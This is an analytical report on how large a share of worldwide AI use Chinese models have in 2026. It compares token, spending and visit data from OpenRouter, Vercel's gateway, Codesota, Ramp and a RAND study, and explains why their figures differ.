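Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, gave a much larger estimate in *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (26 May 2026). It put OpenRouter's annual rate at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens, which it estimated was 15% to 30% of Google's total, 20% to 40% of OpenAI's and probably more than half that of Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers.

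Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or 38 quadrillion a year, and OpenRouter's 1.5 quadrillion a year is only 4% of that. Google's APIs alone process 19 billion tokens a minute, or 10 quadrillion a year. OpenRouter's volume is 15% of that, which matches the lower end of Menlo's range. Similarly, OpenRouter's volume is 19% of the roughly 7.9 quadrillion a year that OpenAI's APIs were processing in March, a figure that excludes ChatGPT. The upper ends of both ranges would require API volumes of about half these levels, so Menlo may have included older figures. Its numbers are reasonable for comparing OpenRouter with other services for developers, but wrong for comparing it with everything Google processes.

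OpenRouter's share may have risen since. Sacra put its volume at about 8 trillion tokens a day in the summer, and it reached about 36 trillion by late November, ten times the level in May. Google's and China's totals will have grown too, but without newer figures it's impossible to tell whether they kept pace.

### What the platform's share fixes

The worldwide share of Chinese models is a weighted average of their share on OpenRouter and their share everywhere else. If w is OpenRouter's fraction of all tokens, then:

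global share = w × share on OpenRouter + (1 − w) × share elsewhere

Suppose OpenRouter handles 2% of the world's AI use, the top of the likely range, and Chinese models have 60% of its tokens. OpenRouter's traffic then adds 0.02 × 60%, or 1.2 percentage points, to Chinese models' worldwide share. Their share of the other 98% is unknown, so the worldwide share could be anywhere from 1.2%, if nobody outside OpenRouter used Chinese models, to 99.2%, if everybody used only them.

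If Chinese models' share on OpenRouter is 45% instead of 60%, their worldwide share could be anywhere from 0.9% to 98.9%. The discrepancy between Digital Applied's headline and the sum of its table therefore changes the worldwide share by only 0.3 points. Even if OpenRouter handled 5% of the world's AI use, a 60% share on the platform would mean the worldwide share could still be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

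Chinese models' 45% share on OpenRouter matches their share of all AI use only if people outside OpenRouter use them to the same extent. Liao's newsletter shows that this kind of assumption can be badly wrong. It put mainland China at 5% to 6% of token volume and Chinese open models at about 20%, and concluded that use of these models outside China made up about 15% of "global tokens". These figures resemble OpenRouter's. But if China accounted for only 5% to 6% of the world's tokens, its official figure of 140 trillion a day would imply a world total of about 2,500 trillion a day, more than nine times the partial sum.

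### Who is missing from the data

| Group missing from OpenRouter | Known size in spring 2026 | Effect of including it on the Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API customers of American companies | 49 trillion tokens a day for Google and OpenAI | Lowers it |
| People using American chat and search products | ChatGPT: over 900 million weekly users | Lowers it |
| American AI companies' own staff | Over 3 trillion tokens a day in Google's developer tools | Lowers it |
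| Users in China | 140 to 500 trillion tokens a day | Raises it |
| Companies running open-weight models themselves | Unknown | Probably raises it |

Developers who want only Claude or GPT have little reason to use a router, because they can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Those who want an open-weight model need someone to host it, and a router lets them compare hosts. OpenRouter's customers are therefore more likely than other developers to use Chinese models. OpenRouter's data also omit what its customers buy directly. If a firm sent its difficult work straight to Anthropic and its routine work through OpenRouter to DeepSeek, the data would show it using only Chinese models.

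Large companies matter most because of their volume. Pichai said top companies were each processing about 1 trillion tokens a day, so four of them would equal OpenRouter's volume. UK Investor Magazine argues that large Western companies hesitate to use Chinese models because of compliance rules and concerns about where their data goes. If so, the direct customers missing from OpenRouter use Chinese models less than its own customers do.

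Chat and search products outside China run mostly on American models. Because chat questions are short, these products have a larger share of the world's requests than of its tokens, so they matter even more when traffic is counted in queries, as in BB.LV's item. Their audience has continued to grow. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users and more than two million businesses in *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026).

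Users in China have the opposite effect, which could be the largest. American chatbots are mostly unavailable there, so nearly all of the official total should belong to Chinese models. If all of it does, and Google's and OpenAI's totals belong entirely to American models, Chinese models had 52% of the partial sum using the March figure and 80% using the June figure.

These percentages are too high for the world, because the sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. If China's total was 140 trillion tokens a day, another 43 trillion from American models would lower the Chinese share to 45%, and ChatGPT and Anthropic alone might have supplied that much. If China's total was 300 trillion, lowering the share to 45% would take another 238 trillion. Chinese models could therefore have had 45% of the world's tokens in May, or even more. But this estimate rests on an unverified government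 statistic and is unrelated to how developers use OpenRouter.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines are the hardest group to assess. UK Investor Magazine points out that Western companies can avoid some compliance problems by hosting a Chinese model behind their own firewalls, so the most cautious users of Chinese models may be the least likely to appear in a router's data. But companies also download American and European open-weight models, which processed about as many tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 as the Chinese ones. Including self-hosted models would probably raise the Chinese share, because most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, but no one has measured the effect.

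### OpenRouter's users and their tasks

Aubakirova and colleagues' 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens has the most detailed data on who uses OpenRouter. It located users by billing address because more precise data were unavailable or anonymous. North America accounted for less than half of spending for most of the period and Europe for roughly a fifth, while Asia's share rose from about 13% to 31%. Falcao's personal blog post *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage* put 47% of users in the United States and 6% in China.

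OpenRouter's task categories are based on a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, and the classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Among open-weight models, over half of tokens went to roleplay, such as interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters. Chinese open-weight models had a more even mix, with 33% of tokens for roleplay and 39% for programming and technology combined.

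People also used the Chinese developers' models for different purposes. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's. In programming as a whole, Anthropic had more than 60% of spending for most of the year. A Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens therefore combines hobbyists writing stories and programmers fixing code, in proportions that few other services would match. Aubakirova and colleagues say their data don't cover company use, locally hosted models or closed internal systems.

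These shares are now out of date. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens between November 2024 and November 2025, and reached nearly 30% in their peak weeks. Among models from other countries, closed ones averaged 70% and open-weight ones 13.7%. The remaining 3% or so may include closed Chinese models, which would put the total Chinese share slightly above 13%.

The study also suggested that open-weight models, Chinese and other, had settled at roughly 30% of tokens, but this was soon out of date. In a later snapshot, taken after the launch of Tencent's Hy3, the venture capitalist Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69% of the tokens of the named models. That denominator is narrower than the study's, but it can't explain all of the difference, since Chinese open-source developers alone had more than half of all usage on the platform in Sacra's summer figures.

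### Why the data are still useful

OpenRouter records what developers do when switching models is easy. They can often replace one model with another by changing a single line of code. To switch, a company with a direct contract may have to negotiate a new one, repeat its security checks and adapt its software. Tunguz therefore considers the data a good view of the part of the market where developers compare price and performance every day, while acknowledging that it isn't the whole AI economy. UK Investor Magazine calls routers the only real spot market for AI, where buyers have no contracts and competitive pressure appears first.

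Falcao points out that a captive home market can't explain the Chinese lead either, because so few of OpenRouter's users are in China. The 2025 study also found that some groups of DeepSeek users left and came back a month or more later. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these users had tested the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek.

Easy switching also makes the data less useful for prediction. Developers who move to a free model within days may leave just as quickly, and they move the work that is easiest to move. Price may also matter less than the recent growth suggests. Across the models in the 2025 study, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and expensive closed models were still used for much of the demanding work. This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model's price falls. But it gives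 some reason to doubt that low prices alone would persuade customers with contracts to switch.

The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter is good evidence that many developers outside China found them good enough for real work. It would be an early sign of a wider shift only if their share later rose among companies that buy directly from model developers, and OpenRouter has no data on those purchases.

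## What other gateways, spending and website visits show

In April 2026, Chinese models had 52% of the tokens on OpenRouter but at most about 13% on a similar gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. On both gateways they had a smaller share of spending than of tokens. Their share of visits to chatbot websites was smaller still, at no more than about 7% in August 2025, the last month covered in a study by the research institute RAND.

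### Vercel's AI Gateway

Vercel's gateway handled tens of trillions of tokens a month in spring 2026, while OpenRouter handled about 25 trillion a week. Vercel's first monthly report, the *AI Gateway production index*, covers more than 200,000 teams and the seven months to April. In April, Google had 38% of the gateway's tokens, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 13% and xAI 10%. Together, these four American companies had 87%, which leaves about 13% for all other developers, including every Chinese one.

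DeepSeek's V4 models raised its share of tokens from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Chinese models together therefore had at least 17% in May. They had at most 38%, because Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI had about 13%, and Google, which ranked above DeepSeek, had at least 17%. Google had 38% in April and 24% in June, so if its May share was between the two, Chinese models had at most about 31%.

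Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models made up 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but just under 4% of spending. DeepSeek alone had 22.6% of tokens.

Vercel calculates its open-weight share from only four companies, all Chinese, that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. That excludes non-Chinese open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The 29% is a minimum for the Chinese share because it also leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and probably Chinese models hosted by other companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had 66% of tokens in June, so the Chinese share was between 29% and 34%.

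Vercel also found that about one in eight of its enterprise customers used an open-weight model. That count includes Gemma and GPT-OSS, so the share using Chinese models may be smaller.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | DeepSeek's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later 13% | Under 4% | Under 1% | 61% |
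| May | At least 17% | Under 4% | 17% | 65% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 22.6% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About 25% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | – | 64% |
| September | 71% | 23% | – | – |

The July row comes from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the August row from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September row from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) also reported that the share had passed 70%.

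TechCentral.ie gave 13% for April instead of 11%, probably because Vercel revises earlier months. The articles on August and September don't repeat the four-company definition, so Vercel may have widened it. But a wider definition probably doesn't explain the jump in August, because it would also have raised the July figure, which *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) still gave as 36%.

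### Why the two gateways differ

Most of the difference between OpenRouter and Vercel in April came from Xiaomi, Alibaba and StepFun, which all had free models on OpenRouter that spring. They accounted for 30.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in Codesota's data. On Vercel they could have had at most about 2%, because American companies had all but 13%, and the four companies in Vercel's open-weight count (MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot) had 11% to 13%. The other Chinese companies in Codesota's data, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had 22% on OpenRouter, about twice what they and Moonshot had together on Vercel.

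Between April and May, Chinese models' share probably fell on OpenRouter, to between 39% and 46%, as traffic to Alibaba's free model declined. On Vercel, their share rose from at most 13% to at least 17% because of DeepSeek. An analyst with data from only one gateway could therefore have reported either a rise or a fall in Chinese models' share, depending on the gateway.

The gateways also serve different customers. According to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, OpenRouter suits developers who want the cheapest useful model from a long list, while Vercel suits teams that already build their applications on its platform. A third gateway, Kong, suits large companies that want to control which employees and systems can use which models. In Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks*, Kong's chief executive, Augusto Marietti, says Anthropic is clearly ahead in Kong's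 data, but he gives no percentages. Most of Kong's customers use five or six models, usually including an open one.

Model shares also vary with the kind of work. In May, DeepSeek had 49% of coding agents' tokens on Vercel's gateway, almost three times its share of all tokens. In back-office work, where mistakes can have legal or financial consequences, Anthropic had 71% of tokens in April. A gateway with many coding agents could therefore have a high Chinese share even if its customers chose the same models for each task as Vercel's customers do.

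Vercel's data also show how shares of tokens and requests can differ. In April, 22.2% of requests ended with the model calling a tool, such as a program that searches files, and these requests used 58.9% of all tokens. On average, they used 2.7 times as many tokens as the average for all requests and five times as many as requests without a tool call. Vercel reports the ratio to requests without a tool call as 2.6, but that is roughly the ratio to the average for all requests.

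At these average lengths, DeepSeek's 17% of tokens in May would have amounted to about 6% of requests if all its requests had been tool calls, and about 32% if none had been. The lower part of the range is more likely because DeepSeek was so popular with coding agents.

### Tokens compared with money

Codesota estimated spending on OpenRouter by multiplying each company's tokens by an average price. It took the prices from OpenRouter's catalogue on 14 April and weighted them by how much applications used each model. For example, Anthropic's 9.44 trillion tokens over four weeks, at $7.95 per million, come to about $75 million.

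| Company | Share of tokens | Share of estimated dollars | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.47 |
| Alibaba | 12.7% | 4.6% | $0.77 |
| MiniMax | 9.5% | 2.1% | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% | $0.30 |
| Z.ai | 6.0% | 5.2% | $1.82 |
| StepFun | 4.8% | 0.4% | $0.16 |
| All six Chinese companies | 52.3% | 22.2% | $0.90 |
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | $7.95 |
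| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.2% | $5.25 |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% | $1.12 |

The six Chinese companies had over four times as many tokens as Anthropic but less than half as much estimated revenue. Their average price of $0.90 was 80% below the $4.50 average for the other companies Codesota lists. An OpenRouter employee quoted by The Decoder similarly estimated that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less. However, Google's tokens were cheaper on average than Xiaomi's or Z.ai's.

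The total used for the token share column includes the 11% of tokens in "Others", but the total for the dollar share column leaves them out because Codesota couldn't price them without knowing the models. The six companies had 21% of all spending if the "Others" tokens cost as little as the average Chinese token, and 16% if they cost as much as Anthropic's.

Free models make the estimate less reliable. Codesota applied 14 April prices to all four weeks, but Xiaomi had given MiMo-V2-Pro away until 2 April. The estimate therefore counts spending on trillions of tokens that were free. In the extreme case that nobody paid for any of Xiaomi's tokens, the six companies' share of estimated spending would fall from 22% to 14%.

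Codesota used the same April prices for its chart of the whole previous year. For spring 2025, this method gives Chinese models about 2% of dollars and 15% of tokens. Codesota says expensive models used to cost even more, so the chart probably understates those models' share of spending in the earlier weeks. The dollar shares would still be correct if every company had since cut its prices by the same percentage.

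Prices can change a lot within months. The finance software company Ramp found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that American businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in late summer 2026, 41% less than the March peak of $1.15. Part of the fall came from businesses choosing cheaper models, which a calculation with fixed company prices would miss.

Vercel also estimates spending. Because some customers pay model developers directly with their own API keys, it values every request at the developer's list price, ignoring discounts. In June, the four largest American companies accounted for 95% of this spending. Chinese models therefore accounted for between 4% and 5% of it, although they had about 30% of the tokens.

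This gap narrowed as developers began using more expensive Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and accounted for nearly all the rise in open-weight spending in July. Vaughan-Nichols calculated from the August data that closed models' tokens still cost about 7.8 times as much as open-weight ones. By Vercel's November report, Anthropic's share of spending had halved since December to about 32%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

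Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found a similar gap between usage and revenue in its July 2026 report on open models. According to taz's *Report zu offenen KI-Modellen*, open and partly open models had a fifth of usage but 4% of revenue. These figures don't cover Chinese models alone, because the category includes models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Mozilla also reported that Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to over 45% in April 2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Both percentages match Digital Applied's, so Mozilla probably repeated the agency's claim or one of its sources, and its figures shouldn't count as a second measurement.

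### American businesses

Ramp uses its customers' payments to estimate how many American businesses buy AI from each company. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in July 2026 and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Of the businesses that paid for any AI, 6.1% used a model-serving platform, which offers many companies' models, including Chinese ones.

These percentages have different denominators, since the first two are shares of all businesses. In Ramp's August data, platform use was 6.4% among businesses that pay for AI and 3.6% among all businesses. Anthropic's share of all businesses that month was 43.8%, about twelve times as high.

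These figures are shares of businesses, not of money or tokens, so a business that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the median platform user spent $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for the median business that paid for AI. A small group of businesses could therefore buy a large share of all tokens.

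Ramp calls platform use an imperfect proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. It overstates their use because the platforms also sell closed American models, and 96.4% of the businesses on them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. But it misses businesses that run Chinese models on their own machines or pay a Chinese developer directly. Until recently, very few businesses paid one directly. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026*, 0.3% of American companies in Ramp's data paid DeepSeek in January 2025, and this soon fell to 0.1%. In June 2026, DeepSeek led Ramp's list of trending software vendors, though a company can lead such a list with few customers.

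Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) suggested that the rise in platform use from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July might reflect interest in Kimi K3. But the share had already reached 5.8% in June, before Moonshot released that model on 16 July.

Ramp's data also suggest that the July estimates for American companies on OpenRouter cover few American businesses. Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60% describes the tokens of companies that use OpenRouter. If Ramp's customers are typical, only about one in sixteen American businesses that pay for AI uses OpenRouter or a similar platform. Most of the others buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or other American companies, and their tokens aren't in Bloomberg's figure.

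### Visits to chatbot websites

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), measures chatbot use by counting visits from 135 countries to the main American and Chinese chatbot websites. The main dataset runs from April 2024 to May 2025, and some results extend to August 2025. Monthly visits grew from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025.

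DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within two months the Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to Chinese sites grew by 460%, but American sites kept growing, so DeepSeek seems to have attracted mostly new or additional use. By August, American sites had about 93% of visits, so the Chinese share must have fallen to 7% or less, roughly half its peak.

Chinese models' share of website visits varied widely between countries. It was more than 10% in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11, mostly developing countries and countries with close ties to China. Price probably affected website visits less than gateway traffic, because most people use the free versions of chatbots.

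A visit can include one question or fifty, and website data leave out mobile apps and requests made by software. The study also ended before most of the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter and Vercel, so it is too old to describe May 2026.

User numbers from spring 2026 allow only a rough check. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and ByteDance's Doubao had 155 million. If ChatGPT were the only chatbot from outside China and everyone asked the same number of questions, Chinese chatbots would need about 740 million weekly users to receive 45% of all questions, nearly five times as many as Doubao had. Including Google's Gemini and other chatbots from outside China would raise that number. China's population is large enough to make this possible, especially with several popular chatbots.

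### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Whose use it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Four weeks to 14 April 2026 | 52% | Developers, including users of free models |
| Estimated dollars on OpenRouter | Same | 22% | Same |
| Tokens on Vercel | April 2026 | At most about 13% | Teams building applications |
| Tokens on Vercel | May 2026 | 17% to 38% | Same |
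| Estimated dollars on Vercel | June 2026 | 4% to 5% | Same |
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | At most about 7% | People using chatbots in 135 countries |

Ramp's 6.1% doesn't belong in this table because it counts businesses that have access to Chinese models, whether or not they use them.

Data from the gateways and from Ramp both show that American developers and businesses used Chinese models, or services that offer them, more in summer 2026 than at the start of the year. The website data show that such growth can reverse, at least when it depends on one popular release. The levels of use differ between sources mainly because cheap models attract work that uses many tokens, and because developers who choose a gateway are more willing to try them than most businesses or chatbot users.

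Vercel's data is the closest independent comparison for Digital Applied's token share because it also measures tokens in April. Chinese models' share there was at most 13%, so neither 45% nor 60% was typical of gateways in general.

No other measure closely matches BB.LV's "queries to AI systems". If a query is a question typed by a person, website visits come nearest, but the RAND figure is at least nine months older than BB.LV's item. If a query is any call to a model, OpenRouter's request share for October, between 45.7% and 54.0%, has the right unit, but it covers a single platform and dates from five months after the claim.
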